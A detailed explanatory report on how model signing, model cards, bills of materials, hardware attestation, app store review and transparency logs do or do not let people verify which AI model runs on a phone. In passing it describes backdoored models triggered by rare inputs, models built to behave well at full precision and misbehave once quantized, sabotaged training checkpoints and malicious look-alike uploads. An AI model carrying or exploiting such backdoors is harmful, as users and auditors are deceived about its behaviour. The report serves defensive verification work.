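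A login can also be stolen. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, notes that when a registry signs whatever people upload, a release uploaded with a stolen login token gets the same signature as a genuine one. In *No, not RSA-2048*, the security company Chainguard describes a flaw it found in Sigstore that could give an intruder permanent signing access from one stolen token.

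### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, shortly before the first stable version of the OMS software came out. Each signed model carries a badge, and users can download the signature and check it themselves.

NVIDIA illustrates the badge with the catalogue page for Llama 3.1, a model made by Meta but signed there by NVIDIA. The signature lets a user confirm that the file is the one NVIDIA published, but the user has to trust NVIDIA that it matches Meta's release. NVIDIA signs just before publication, whereas CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter the model in between. A signature made at publication would cover the altered file and verify correctly.

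Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and data, signs models for the people who upload them. In July 2025, OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) described this as a prototype that used the uploader's identity on the site. A year later, in the podcast episode OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's AI working group, said Kaggle's upload software creates the signature automatically.

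The person who uploads a model may not have made it. Maruseac mentions that security researchers have put malicious models on Hugging Face, another sharing site, under the Llama name to show that a name isn't enough. If one of these researchers signed such a model under their own identity, it would pass a check for that identity. The signature protects only users who know which account belongs to Meta and check for it.

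IBM and the AI company Cohere adopted model signing around the end of 2025, according to OpenSSF's report *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026). IBM calls the feature experimental and warns that it may change in ways that break existing uses.

The software that loads models mostly leaves checking to the user. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, wanted a check every time somebody uses a model. In July 2026, Maruseac still spoke of a future in which PyTorch and JAX, two widely used frameworks for running models, would refuse to load a model whose signature failed the check. Maruseac also said volunteers could add signature checks to Ollama, a program that downloads and runs models on personal computers. Version 1.2 of the signing software was then due soon, and version 2 was waiting for a new file format.

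These adopters all publish models for others to download. Google's announcement also discusses model-sharing sites and frameworks but does not mention AICore or Gemini Nano. A signature on a bundled model helps a phone user only if the app's developer checked it or built the app to check it.

### CoSAI's maturity levels

CoSAI's paper divides adoption into three levels. At level 1, basic artifact integrity, the maker signs the finished model as a single object, without describing how it was made. NVIDIA's signatures, as the company describes them, fit this level.

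At level 2, the signature on a derived model also records which model it came from, so the signatures form a chain. Google says that Gemini Nano 4 comes from Gemma 4. With level 1 signatures on both, a checker could confirm that Google released each file, but would have only Google's public statements as evidence that one came from the other. At level 2, Google would sign a statement linking those two exact files. The checker would still have to trust Google that the link is real, but Google could not later deny having made the statement.

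Level 3 adds signed, structured information about how the developers made and tested the model. An organisation's software can check this information against the organisation's rules before allowing the model to run.

OMS is awkward to use beyond level 1. Each signature file can hold only one kind of statement, so Maruseac expects a model with a long history to need tens of extra files. Version 2 is meant to combine the statements, including ones such as "model B is produced from quantization of a model A". The working group first proposed putting each signature on its own line of a single document. Maruseac pointed out that somebody could delete a line. The remaining signatures would still be valid, and a reader might not know that anything was missing.

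### Why the publisher's hash does not match the phone's file

Signing the original weights does little for a phone user if the phone holds a quantized copy. Hashes "break after any weight modification" (*Training Leaves Traces*, 2026), and quantization modifies nearly all the weights, even though the model behaves much the same afterwards. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026), a paper on recognizing related models, found that one method of comparing weights directly could not be applied to quantized models because they store numbers in an incompatible form. Even converting a model to another file format without rounding any weights can change the hash, because the new file may order or label the same numbers differently.

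An obvious remedy is to repeat the conversion. A checker would take the signed original, quantize it in the same way and compare the result with the file on the device. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) explains why this often won't work. It treats the quantized file $Q$ as the output of a process $\mathcal{T}$ with five inputs:

$$Q = \mathcal{T}(W, \theta, C, M, E)$$

Here $W$ is the original weights and $\theta$ is the quantization recipe, such as how many bits to use. $C$ is calibration data, which comes from running the model on sample text to see which weights matter most. $M$ is the other parts of the file, such as the tokenizer. $E$ is the environment, including the version of the quantization software, the type of processor and the settings for decimal arithmetic. A signature on $W$ fixes only the first of these five.

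Differences in the environment, which are easy to overlook, can change the file's hash. Computers round the results of decimal arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. A quantizer then rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values. If a weight lies almost exactly halfway between two of them, that digit can decide which one it gets. If even one weight gets a different value, the hash of the whole file changes.

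Two people can honestly convert the same signed weights and get files with different hashes. A mismatch therefore isn't evidence of tampering, and the checker can't tell a harmless difference from a deliberate one from the hashes alone. A record of the build environment would help, but GGUF, a common format for quantized models, has no field for it.

CoSAI says that whoever changes a model, whether by fine-tuning, distillation or quantization, must sign the result. For a bundled model, a volunteer with no connection to the maker may have done the conversion, and the signature would then identify the volunteer. For a system model, the maker prepares the version that goes on the device, so Google or Apple could sign that exact file or publish its hash. They would need a separate signature or hash for each version and size of the model, and possibly more, because AICore chooses optimizations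 to suit the hardware.

### Adapters and prompts outside the manifest

A manifest covers only the files it lists, so a check of the base model's files would succeed with or without an adapter. If the adapter is in the model's folder, the OMS tool should detect that it is not on the signed list. However, version 1.1 added an option to ignore unlisted files, which is convenient when someone has added a harmless note to the folder. A successful check with that option on is no evidence that an adapter is absent. Version 1.1 also began recording which files the signer chose to leave out, so a checker can identify them.

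The check doesn't cover an adapter stored elsewhere on the device, or a system prompt in the app's code or on a server. Developers can sign these too, because OMS treats a model as a collection of files and doesn't distinguish weights from other data. A developer who signs the prompt would need to sign it again after every change.

### What a valid signature leaves open

CoSAI states that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It also does not show that the model came out as its makers intended. Google argues for signing on the assumption that nobody has compromised the training systems. Maruseac shows how that assumption can fail with an example in which interns sabotaged other interns' work by altering a saved copy of a partly trained model, and training then resumed from that copy. A company that didn't notice the change would sign the resulting model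 in good faith.

A valid signature may also belong to the wrong model. The Linux documentation warns that the kernel's built-in signature check does not prevent someone from swapping one signed file for another. If a maker has signed both a large model and a small one, or both last year's version and this year's, each will pass a check that tests only whether the maker signed it. The checker has to know which hash or manifest belongs to the model the app claims to run.

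A matching hash or a valid signature also doesn't prove that the device used the file. The check covers the file only at the moment when the software reads it, so CoSAI recommends repeating it just before loading the model into memory. *Sentry* (2025) checks even later, by hashing the model's layers on the graphics processor that will run them. It produces a hash for each layer and one for the whole model. Its simplest method first copies all the layers into one continuous stretch of memory, which requires extra memory equal to the size of the model. Another method avoids this by hashing the layers separately. The design uses CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system for its own processors, and phones don't have those processors.

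Even a hash of the weights in memory doesn't show that those weights produced a particular answer. In March 2026, Sharif proposed a standard under which a system would sign each output together with the version of the model that produced it, and wrote that no production system did this. The proposal was one person's draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and it expired in October. Sharif was advocating a new standard when assessing existing systems, but the assessment is consistent with how OMS works, since an OMS signature covers files, not prompts or replies.

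### Is there a published hash for any system model?

It is unclear whether Apple, Google, Microsoft or any other maker publishes a hash of a system model's weights. If none does, a phone owner who managed to compute the hash would have no published value to compare it with.

The owner would also need access to the file, and phone operating systems restrict access to their own data. Even without a reference value, someone with access could compare hashes to find out whether two phones hold the same file or whether an update has replaced it. This would have shown the developer who got different results from two iPhones that the model files differed, but not which model either phone had.

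## What does a signed model card add?

A model card is a short document in which a developer describes a model, usually including its intended use, known risks, training and test scores. It may be the only place a phone owner can find out whether anyone tested the model for safety.

Developers write ordinary model cards themselves, so readers have to take their word for the contents, as *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) points out. A card names the model but usually doesn't identify an exact file. A developer can replace the weights and forget to update the card, and somebody else can copy the card to a different model. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) describes a core gap in AI security in which developers rarely use cryptography to tie their claims about training and testing to the files.

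The gap is wider on phones. Google says Gemini Nano 4 Full comes from Gemma 4 E4B, but test scores in a card for the Gemma model would describe a different file from the one on the phone. The only card for Apple's larger on-device model seems to be one that Simon, an outsider, put together.

### Bills of materials

A bill of materials lists a product's components in a format that software can read. SPDX and CycloneDX, two formats that programmers already use for ordinary software, now have parts for AI. Version 3.0.1 of the SPDX specification (SPDX, 2024) includes AI models and datasets, and its *AI* profile sets out a standard way to document them.

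Test scores and a safety assessment are optional in an SPDX record. ND-CRANE's *SPDX 3.0 AI Package*, which compares the format with Hugging Face's model cards, lists the supplier, download location, version, purpose and release time as compulsory. According to SPDX's *safetyRiskAssessment* page, the safety field holds a risk category from the EU's method for general product safety, which differs from the categories in the EU's AI Act. In an example record from SPDX AI, the entry for F1, a common measure of accuracy, contains only the name and the score, 0.4669192. It doesn't identify the test data or who ran the test.

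CycloneDX reserves property names for a model's tokenizer and prompt, so a record can cover more than the weights.

A bill of materials can also contain the model's hash, and the ISO/IEC draft international standard for SPDX 3 defines an entry for hashes. The hash ties the record to one file but not to an author, because anyone can write a record and put a hash in it. Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, objects that SPDX and CycloneDX document where a model came from without any cryptographic verification. The record also needs a signature, as in Tan and colleagues' design, which packages a CycloneDX record with Sigstore signatures.

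### Who signs the claim?

CoSAI recommends that developers sign a model's files and also claims about its properties. Such a claim has the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A", where P might be a benchmark score. The developer can put the model card inside the signed statement that lists the model's hashes. Then nobody can change the card or move it to another model without invalidating the signature.

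A signed claim may still be false. CoSAI responds that people who discover a false claim can trust its author less in future. That helps a company choosing between suppliers, but it is little help to someone whose phone came with one system model.

If a developer signs a card stating that an outside laboratory tested the model, the signature shows only that the developer made that claim. To confirm the test, the laboratory has to sign its own statement giving the result and the hash of the file it tested. CoSAI's scheme allows this because anyone can add a separate signed claim about a model.

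Duddu and colleagues describe a Hugging Face tool that works in a similar way. The developer must send the model to a trusted certifier, which measures some properties and signs the results. The certifier can sign only what it can measure, so it can't confirm the makeup of training data that the developer has to keep secret, or that the developer used a particular training method.

### Refusing files without evidence

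Signed claims protect people only if someone checks them. Tan and colleagues propose that an organisation's software automatically check every model file before anyone trains, fine-tunes or deploys it. The software would check that the signed claims match the file's hash, scan the file for dangerous code, and then allow, block or quarantine the file.

In one example, a team downloads a model from a public site. Nobody has signed the claims about it, and the file is in a format that can run hidden code when a program opens it. The gate quarantines the file and records what is missing and how to fix it. If the organisation also opens the file in an isolated test environment and it tries to contact an outside server, the gate can block the file.

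In this four-page position paper, Tan and colleagues plan to measure how much the gate slows work down and how often it stops harmless files, but they haven't run these tests yet. They accept that the gate can't reliably detect a subtle backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that only a rare input triggers. The gate would suit an app developer who bundles a downloaded model.

### Proving a property without revealing the data

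In Duddu, Das and colleagues (2023), in *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning*, the researchers introduced the term "ML property attestation" for methods that let a developer prove something about a model to a checker. Their example was a regulator who wants to know whether the training data includes enough women, when the developer can't hand over the data. They set four requirements:

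- The checker learns nothing else about the training data.
- The method rarely accepts data that lacks the property or rejects data that has it.
- It still rarely accepts bad data when the developer tries to cheat.
- The computing and communication costs are acceptable.

No single method they considered met all four, so they combined two. In the one that needs less computation, the checker trains many models, some on data with the required property and some on data without it. It then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart by the weights in their first layer, and applies this classifier to the developer's model. In the method that needs more computation, the developer splits the data into two random-looking shares and sends them to two servers whose owners don't cooperate. Together the servers check the property and retrain the model, and neither sees the data.

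The checker can either limit wrongful acceptances to 5% and let rejected developers ask for the expensive check, or limit wrongful rejections to 5% and apply the expensive check to a random sample of accepted models.

### Laminator

The expensive method repeats the training for every verification. In Laminator, some of the same researchers avoided this by running the work once inside a TEE and having the hardware sign a record of it. To attest a model's accuracy:

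1. The processor loads a test program into the TEE and hashes its code.
2. The program reads the model and the test data, and hashes both.
3. It runs the test and calculates the score.
4. The hardware signs a report containing the code's hash and the program's results.

Leaving out the code's hash, the signed content is

$$\mathrm{Sign}\big(h(M),\ h(D),\ A\big)$$

where $h(M)$ is the model's hash, $h(D)$ is the test data's hash and $A$ is the accuracy. Other programs attest how the developer trained the model, the makeup of the training data, or that the model produced a particular answer. The checker's software verifies the reports and merges them into a model card.

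The checker has to know what the test program does, because the hardware would also sign a report from a program that always gave a score of 99%. Laminator's checker therefore keeps a list of approved programs and the claims allowed for each. Even with an approved program, a developer could run several tests and publish only the best result.

Duddu and colleagues tested Laminator on six small classifiers, the largest with 14.7 million weights, using SGX, Intel's TEE for ordinary processors. Attesting accuracy added at most 0.35% to the running time, attesting training at most 0.32%, and attesting the makeup of the data at most 2.05%.

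Attesting a single answer increased the response time by 40% to 3,955%, because the hardware took 23 to 32 milliseconds to sign a report and the smallest model answered in less than one. The trusted execution environment (TEE) can instead attest a signing key once and use it for every answer, which cut the added time to between 17% and 117% in the researchers' measurements.

### Attesting language models

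Laminator runs entirely inside a TEE on an ordinary processor, which is too slow for language models. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes three of Laminator's designers, adds a graphics processor. It uses an Nvidia H100 and Intel's TDX, which isolates a whole virtual machine. Its test models included Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Phi-4-Mini. The last two have about 4 billion weights each, not many more than Apple's smaller on-device model has.

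Large datasets were a problem because they may not fit in protected memory. Training software reads records from the disk in random order, and an intruder could change a record after the TEE had hashed the dataset. PAL\*M hashes each record as the software reads it and multiplies the results:

$$H(D) = \prod_i h(d_i, i)$$

Here $h(d_i, i)$ turns record $d_i$ and its position $i$ into a number, and the multiplication uses remainders after division by a large prime. The software can read the records in any order and get the same product. Because $h$ includes each record's position, the product also reveals whether somebody has swapped two records.

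PAL\*M can attest several steps in a fine-tuned model's lifecycle. Its fine-tuning record contains the hashes of the original model, tokenizer, training settings, data, any adapter and the finished model. A checker can match the finished model's hash to the model hash in a test record.

| What the TEE attested | Share of running time |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.1–2.3% |
| Quantizing Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8% |
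| MMLU test, with questions in protected memory | 0.9–2.5% |
| MMLU test, with questions on disk | 7.7–11.2% |
| A session of 50 prompts | 3.8–11.4% |
| A single answer | 46–66% |

Chantasantitam and colleagues measured this overhead against a machine that already had TDX switched on, so their figures don't include the overhead of TDX itself. The design also relies on nobody physically tampering with the hardware.

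### A hidden test on a hidden model

A developer may refuse to give its weights to an auditor, and the auditor may refuse to reveal the test in case the developer trains the model to pass it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, let each side keep its secret. Their procedure has three stages:

1. If the model is too large, a TEE quantizes it and signs the hashes of the original and the smaller copy.
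2. The developer and the auditor check which software a TEE has loaded, then send it the encrypted model and test. The TEE runs the test, signs the score with the hashes of the model and test, and publishes the result in a transparency log.
3. A user sends a prompt to a TEE running the model, and gets back an answer with a signed record linking it to the model, the prompt and the score.

The prototype ran a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on an ordinary processor without the enclave and $0.12 on a graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues report the cost as 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but that ratio matches the price without the enclave. With the enclave, their prices give a ratio of about 48.

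They expect a TEE with a graphics processor to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold. Chantasantitam and colleagues' results suggest that attestation itself would account for little of that overhead.

Users of such a system can't see the test. They have to trust the auditor and the regulator, who agree on the test beforehand, and the hardware maker, which was Amazon in the prototype.

### The draft at the IETF

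Sharif's draft would link signed records of a model's training data, its weights, any quantization, its deployment and each answer it gives. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so a checker can work back from an answer to the training data. The quantization record also gives the size of the rounding errors in each layer, since unusually large errors may indicate tampering. The chain doesn't include a record of tests on the finished model, so it wouldn't support a claim about safety testing.

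The draft is not a standard. Such drafts lapse after six months unless the author submits a new version, and Sharif's appears to have lapsed. *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), a narrower individual draft, is still current. Its third version, issued in July, expires on 6 January 2027. It links a model's identity to the hashes of a prompt and its answer, for models that run in TEEs.

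### Example: "this fine-tune passed a safety test"

Suppose an app's developer publishes this claim in a signed card. The developer tested the fine-tune on a server at 16 bits per weight, and the phone has a 4-bit copy. To rely on the claim, the phone's owner would need signed evidence of each of the following:

| What somebody must sign | Which published systems supply it |
|---|---|
| The hash of the fine-tune that the developer tested | The OpenSSF signing format. Chantasantitam and colleagues also attest how the developer made the fine-tune |
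| The test data, test program and score, together with that hash | Duddu and colleagues for small classifiers; Schnabl and colleagues and Chantasantitam and colleagues for models of up to 8 billion weights |
| Approval of the test and its pass mark by someone other than the developer | CoSAI allows separate signed claims, but someone has to make them |
| The link between the tested fine-tune and the 4-bit copy | Schnabl and colleagues; Chantasantitam and colleagues |
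| The system prompt and safety filters during the test and in the app | None of these systems has a separate entry for them |
| The phone's use of the 4-bit copy to produce an answer | These systems attest answers only on servers |

The pass mark matters because a TEE can attest only a number. Schnabl and colleagues' 4-bit model produced toxic text in 2.4% of test cases, and a person has to decide whether that rate is low enough to pass.

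The link between the two copies shows that one file came from the other, but not that they behave alike. In Schnabl and colleagues' tests, the 4-bit Llama scored 51.4% on MMLU and the 16-bit version 58.9%, although part of the gap came from answers that the scoring software couldn't read. Sharif cites research in which attackers made models that seemed harmless at full precision but misbehaved once quantized, with a success rate of 88.7%. The developer could avoid this problem by testing the 4-bit copy directly.

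## What do app stores and operating systems check?

Few phone owners will ever verify the signature on a model file. They rely on the app store and the operating system, which check nearly all the software that reaches a phone. A bundled model goes through the store's review and signing process along with its app. A system model comes through the operating system maker's update channels.

### What reviewers look for

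Suppose a developer submits a note-taking app to Apple and claims on its store page that it summarizes notes on the phone using Llama. According to Apple's *App Review Guidelines*, experts review every app and Apple scans each one for malware. As of April 2026, Apple required an app's description to "accurately reflect the app's core experience" and banned hidden features. If a developer marketed an app misleadingly, Apple could remove the app and close the developer's account.

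If the app ran a smaller model than the developer claimed, Apple could reject it for having a false description, but the reviewer would first have to notice. The reviewer can try the app and read its summaries, but these might look fine even with the smaller model. Apple's rules on safety and performance don't require the developer to name the model or to supply a hash or signature for it.

Apple requires evidence for some other claims. If an app measures something about the user's health, the developer must disclose the data and method behind any claim of accuracy, and Apple rejects the app if it can't validate them. Google goes further with loan apps in India. Its *Developer Program Policy* (2026) requires the developer to submit a licence and the app to be on a list kept by India's central bank. An app that connects users with lenders must also name them in its description. Stores can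 therefore check who is behind a product when there is an official list, but no such list exists for AI models.

Google Play's rules on AI mostly concern what a model produces. Google's *AI-Generated Content* policy covers chatbots and apps that generate images or video, and requires developers to prevent banned content, such as material that exploits children. Google holds developers responsible for their apps' output, whichever model produced it. *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (Aquino, 2026), an August announcement from Google, addresses sexual images made without the subject's consent. The note-taking app could switch from Llama to another model without breaking these rules.

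Apple's rule changes during 2026 don't seem to fill the gap. The June revision set stricter rules for low-quality apps and barred developers from sending spam through Live Activities, a kind of live notification (MacRumors, *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps*, 2026). Apple revised the rules again on 16 October. According to a machine-written summary published by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, Apple extended its rules on user-generated content to apps for creating content with AI and added requirements for the accuracy of promotional material. The summary mentions no check of a model's identity.

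The rule that comes closest to covering a model's identity is about personal data. iDrop News' *Apple's New App Store Rules Aim to Stamp Out Copycat Apps* reports that Apple requires developers to disclose when an app will share personal data with "third-party AI" and to get the user's explicit permission. Reviewers enforce this rule. In the forum thread *iOS App Review*, a developer quotes a rejection notice that faults an app for not identifying who receives the data. The app did most of its work on the device, but the reviewer said it appeared to send personal data to an outside AI service.

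The rule requires a developer to identify who receives the data, but not necessarily which model processes it. An app could truthfully disclose that it sends notes to a particular company while using a cheaper model from that company than the one it advertises. The rule doesn't apply if the app sends nothing to anyone.

Neither Apple nor Google appears to require reviewers to confirm which model an app runs.

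### What an app's signature covers

Android apps reach the phone as APK files, packages that contain the program and its resources. When the phone installs an app, it checks a digital signature that covers the package's contents. If the developer put the model inside the package, the signature also covers the model's weights, and changing even one weight after signing would make the check fail. The check would still pass if the developer had packaged the wrong model.

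Someone other than the developer may sign the final package. Google introduced the Android App Bundle format in 2018 and has required it for new apps on Google Play since 2021. The developer uploads a bundle, and Google generates and signs the APKs that users receive. Draschbacher and Maar, researchers at Graz University of Technology, point out that developers have to hand over their signing key, which lets the store's operator change an app before delivering it.

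Google introduced code transparency to address this concern. The scheme is optional and works as follows, according to Google's *Code transparency for app bundles*:

1. The developer's software lists the app's compiled code files with their hashes.
2. The developer signs the list with a separate key that Google never receives, and includes the list in the bundle.
3. Anyone with the finished app can hash its code files and compare them with the list.
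4. They also compare the signing key with the developer's public key, which they must get directly from the developer.

The list covers DEX files, which hold compiled Android code, and native libraries, which hold code compiled for a particular processor. Google states that the list excludes all other files, including resources and assets. Developers normally store model weights as assets. If somebody replaced the Llama file in the note-taking app and re-signed the package, a code transparency check would still succeed because the code would be unchanged.

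Developers can also download the files that Google Play distributes and inspect them, according to Google's *Android App Bundle frequently asked questions*. To check the model, the note-taking app's developer could extract it from the finished package and compare its hash with that of the original. A user could make the same comparison only if the developer had published the original model's hash.

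### Models that arrive after review

Many apps download their models when first opened, because including the weights would make the app too large. Users may later get a different model from the one the reviewer saw. The app's signature doesn't change, because the model isn't part of the signed package.

Apple doesn't allow an iPhone app to download code that "introduces or changes features or functionality of the app". A model's weights are data that the app's existing code reads, so on an ordinary reading this rule doesn't stop a developer from replacing them. The Mac App Store's rule also bans downloading "resources" that add functionality or significantly change the app from what reviewers saw, so it could cover a new model that gave a Mac app new abilities.

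The iPhone rules on downloaded code and accurate descriptions also apply in the European Union and Japan when developers distribute apps outside the App Store. The Mac rule applies only to apps from Apple's store.

Google Play makes a similar distinction. As of 2025, its policies barred apps from downloading executable code, such as DEX files and native libraries, from anywhere except Google Play. A file of weights isn't executable code in this sense.

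Even with a stricter rule, reviewers would find it hard to police later changes, because they can examine only the weights and prompts that an app fetches during the review.

### Why iPhone apps are hard to compare

An outsider can test whether an app matches its published source code by compiling the code with the same tools the developer used and comparing the result with the app from the store. If the build is reproducible, the two should match apart from the signature.

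The messaging app Signal supports reproducible builds on Android. In *Binaries Under Doormats*, davek writes that Signal can't offer them on iPhones because Apple makes them "impossible for apps". The main obstacle is that Apple encrypts the executable code of App Store apps as copy protection, so the downloaded program doesn't match what the developer compiled. "Impossible" is slightly too strong, because Telegram, another messaging app, has published a procedure for iPhones, though it requires a phone with some of Apple's protections removed.

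The encryption affects an app's code more than its model. Weights stored as an ordinary resource file may still be readable in the package, unless the developer encrypted them separately, which Apple's Core ML software allows. If the weights are readable, an outsider could hash the file and find that it matches a public release of Llama. But the app's code would still be encrypted, so the outsider couldn't read it to check whether the app loads that file or another one.

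### How a phone checks its own system

Each time a phone starts, it checks its system software in a process called verified boot. Code that the manufacturer fixed in the chip checks the signature on the next program to run. That program checks the one after it, and so on up to the operating system. After that, Android uses a signed hash tree to protect its system files, and Apple protects the iPhone's in a similar way.

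These checks cover the files that came with the operating system. Gemini Nano is downloaded separately, so AICore can replace it without changing any file that the phone checks at startup. According to Google, AICore has no direct internet access and gets its models through another app, Private Compute Services. Apple devices also download their models separately, after the owner turns on Apple Intelligence. Apple and Google presumably have their devices check these downloads before using them.

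### Google's transparency log

A signature doesn't show whether the company meant to publish a release or an insider signed it in secret. Google's *Evolving Verifiable Trust* calls a signature a "certificate of origin" and an entry in a transparency log a "certificate of intent". Google already kept a log of the system software for its Pixel phones. In May 2026 it extended this practice to its own Android apps and to Mainline modules, the parts of Android that it updates through Google Play.

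Android Authority's *Google's got a new tool* (2026) gives the example of an early internal version of an app. Google may have signed it, so a phone would accept it, but it could contain exploitable bugs. Because Google never released that version publicly, it would be missing from the log.

Each entry in the app log has four parts. This is Google's example for Google Play services, an app that provides functions to many others:

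| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Hash of the file | 66aa2d7b…86958f1a |
| Type of hash | SHA256(APK) |
| Package name | com.google.android.gms |
| Version number | 260834035 |

Anyone with an Android phone, a computer and some technical skill can check an app:

1. They connect the phone to the computer and copy the app's files. In the example there are 11, because Android can split an app into a base file and several additions.
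2. They compute the SHA-256 hash of each file.
3. They write each hash in the log's format, with the app's package name and version number.
4. They run Google's verifier, a program with public source code, which tests whether the log contains that entry.

The first version of the log held 1,797,152 entries when Google archived it and started a new one in the third quarter of 2026. Because the log is a Merkle tree, the verifier can link one entry to the root with about 21 hashes instead of comparing every entry. Google also provides a tool that checks every app on a phone and marks each as "true" or "false".

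A "false" result may only mean that the log doesn't cover the app. The log includes only Google's software, so an app from any other company will fail. A Google app last updated before 1 May 2026 will also fail, because Google didn't add older releases, according to Help Net Security's *Google expands Android Binary Transparency to counter supply chain attacks*. The Mainline log covers updates but not the modules that came with the phone. Google's *Android Mainline Modules Transparency* refers readers to the Pixel log for those, which doesn't help owners of Samsung phones.

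Google's guide describes a check that people run themselves, and doesn't describe phones refusing to install software that is missing from the log. The log can therefore expose a secret version of an app only if someone checks a phone that received it.

### Who watches the log?

A company that runs its own log could show different people different copies. One user might get a copy with an extra entry for a version made only for that user, and the check would succeed. Independent parties called witnesses prevent this by tracking the log's root hash and confirming that each new version of the log contains everything in the old one.

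davek, who worked on Google's announcement, describes the log as "independently witnessed". Google's own documents are more cautious. They say Google plans to connect the log to a public network of witnesses, and they encourage outsiders to monitor it in the meantime. Until that happens, a successful check depends on Google showing everyone the same log, or on volunteers noticing if it doesn't.

An older log of Google's system services contains a test entry added by mistake. Google says it can't delete the entry, "which proves that no one can hide malicious entries". One entry isn't enough to prove that, because Google could publish a new log without it. Anyone who had saved the old root hash could detect the change, so the protection depends on people keeping those hashes.

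### Does the log cover Gemini Nano?

AICore, the program that runs Gemini Nano, should be in the log because Google has committed to listing "every Google product app", which includes AICore. 9to5Google lists it among the apps that make up the "Google System". It has also been updated since the log began. According to Jetstream's *Android AICore Migrates to System Services*, a version released around 10 June 2026 moved AICore from the ordinary apps on Google Play to the system services.

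AICore's APK is too small to contain the model's weights. Bayton's *AICore*, a page in a database of Android system apps, gives the APK's size as 1.4 to 5.4 megabytes on the phones that reported it. Two billion weights would take up 250 megabytes even at one bit each, about 46 times the size of the largest APK.

Google's log entries describe APK files, including the extra files of a split app. The Mainline log also accepts APEX files, the format of many system modules. Neither log has an entry type for model weights, and Google's documents on the logs don't mention them. Going by those documents, the log covers the AICore program but not the Gemini Nano weights.

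A logged program can verify another file if it contains that file's hash and rejects files with any other hash. Android uses this method when it compiles system code inside a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the phone. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Use cases*, the virtual machine accepts an input file only if a trusted package supplies the file's root hash. Google doesn't say that AICore does this for Gemini Nano.

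### What the download code reveals

Private Compute Services is more open than AICore because Google publishes its source code. It connects the Private Compute Core, an isolated part of Android that handles sensitive data, to the internet. *Private Compute Core Architecture* (2022) describes how features in the Core get model updates through this service.

In April 2025, the introduction to the code in Google's *Private Compute Services* (2021) listed two ways to download files. "HTTP download" gives access to "static resources like updated ML models". "Protected Download" supports verifying files against a transparency log to ensure that they are official Google files.

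Protected Download is the closest thing in Google's published documents to a log for models. But the introduction doesn't specify which method Gemini Nano uses, and its example for HTTP download is machine-learning models. If Gemini Nano uses HTTP download, there may be no public record of its weights. If it uses Protected Download, the phone may compare the weights with a log, but an owner would need access to that log and the model file to repeat the check. Google's guides to checking apps and modules don't include a similar procedure for models.

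The transparency log can show that a phone has the official version of Private Compute Services, but not that Google built that version from the published code. Showing that would require a reproducible build. Google acknowledges that some components the app relies on are closed source.

Some Android models are deliberately hard to inspect. A server encrypts the models Play Protect uses to detect harmful apps, so that only a protected virtual machine on the phone can decrypt them. Google does this to stop attackers from studying or altering the models, even on a phone whose owner fully controls the operating system. The encryption also prevents an honest owner from hashing the decrypted weights. AICore has permission to manage virtual machines, according to Bayton's list, but the permission alone doesn't show that Gemini Nano runs in one.

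Google has been giving users more information about data that leaves the phone. Android Authority's *New Android 17 QPR2 feature* (2026) describes a test version of Android from August that lets users record and download logs of outgoing data from the Private Compute Core, covering up to 12 hours in detail or three days in less detail. These logs could help someone find out whether a feature sends data to a server, but they don't show which models are downloaded to the phone.

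### Apple's log covers its servers

Apple's transparency log for AI covers the servers of Private Cloud Compute. In *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, Apple invites researchers to check the log's consistency, download the software for each release and run it on a Mac. Apple does not appear to offer anything similar for the model files on iPhones.

Apple gives outsiders more ways to check the software on a remote server than the model on the user's own phone, which is odd from the user's point of view. The usual reason for server logs is that people have to send private data to a machine they don't control. But iPhone owners can't easily read their phone's system files either, and a changed model could affect every answer the phone produces locally.

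davek argues that logging server software without logging the software on the device is "security theater", because a compromised device could intercept requests before they reach the server. davek has a stake in the comparison with Apple, having worked on Google's log. The argument applies to Android too, as long as Google logs the program that loads Gemini Nano and leaves out the weights.

### What a match would prove

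Suppose Google did log the weights of Gemini Nano 4 Full, and an owner managed to hash the file on a phone and found that hash in the log. The owner would know that Google had publicly committed to that file as an official release. Anyone else with the same file could confirm this, and Google couldn't later deny having released it. If Google published only one file for each version, two owners whose files matched the log entry for the same version would also know that their phones held identical weights.

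There may be several official files. The 11 files in the Google Play services example share one package name and version number, and the set varies between phones. Google says that any attempt to send someone a "one-off" version would be detectable, which is true if the version is missing from the log. If Google added it to the log, an outsider would have to recognise its entry among more than a million similar ones. A log of models could have the same problem.

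The owner also couldn't tell from the match which model the file contains, because a log entry only pairs a hash with a name that Google chose.

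## What does attestation on today's phones and AI servers cover?

Remote attestation lets someone check a machine they can't physically access, using a report signed by the machine's hardware. This differs from checking an app against Google's log, which an owner does with the phone in hand. Phones already produce attestation reports for banks and game companies, and some AI servers now produce them for phones.

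### One attestation, step by step

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, named the roles that such systems share. The Internet Engineering Task Force published their work as RFC 9334. One company can fill several roles. When an iPhone checks a server in one of Apple's own data centres before sending it a request, Apple or an Apple device fills all of these:

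| Role | Task | In Private Cloud Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the signed report | The server |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware | Apple, which certifies a key in the server's chip |
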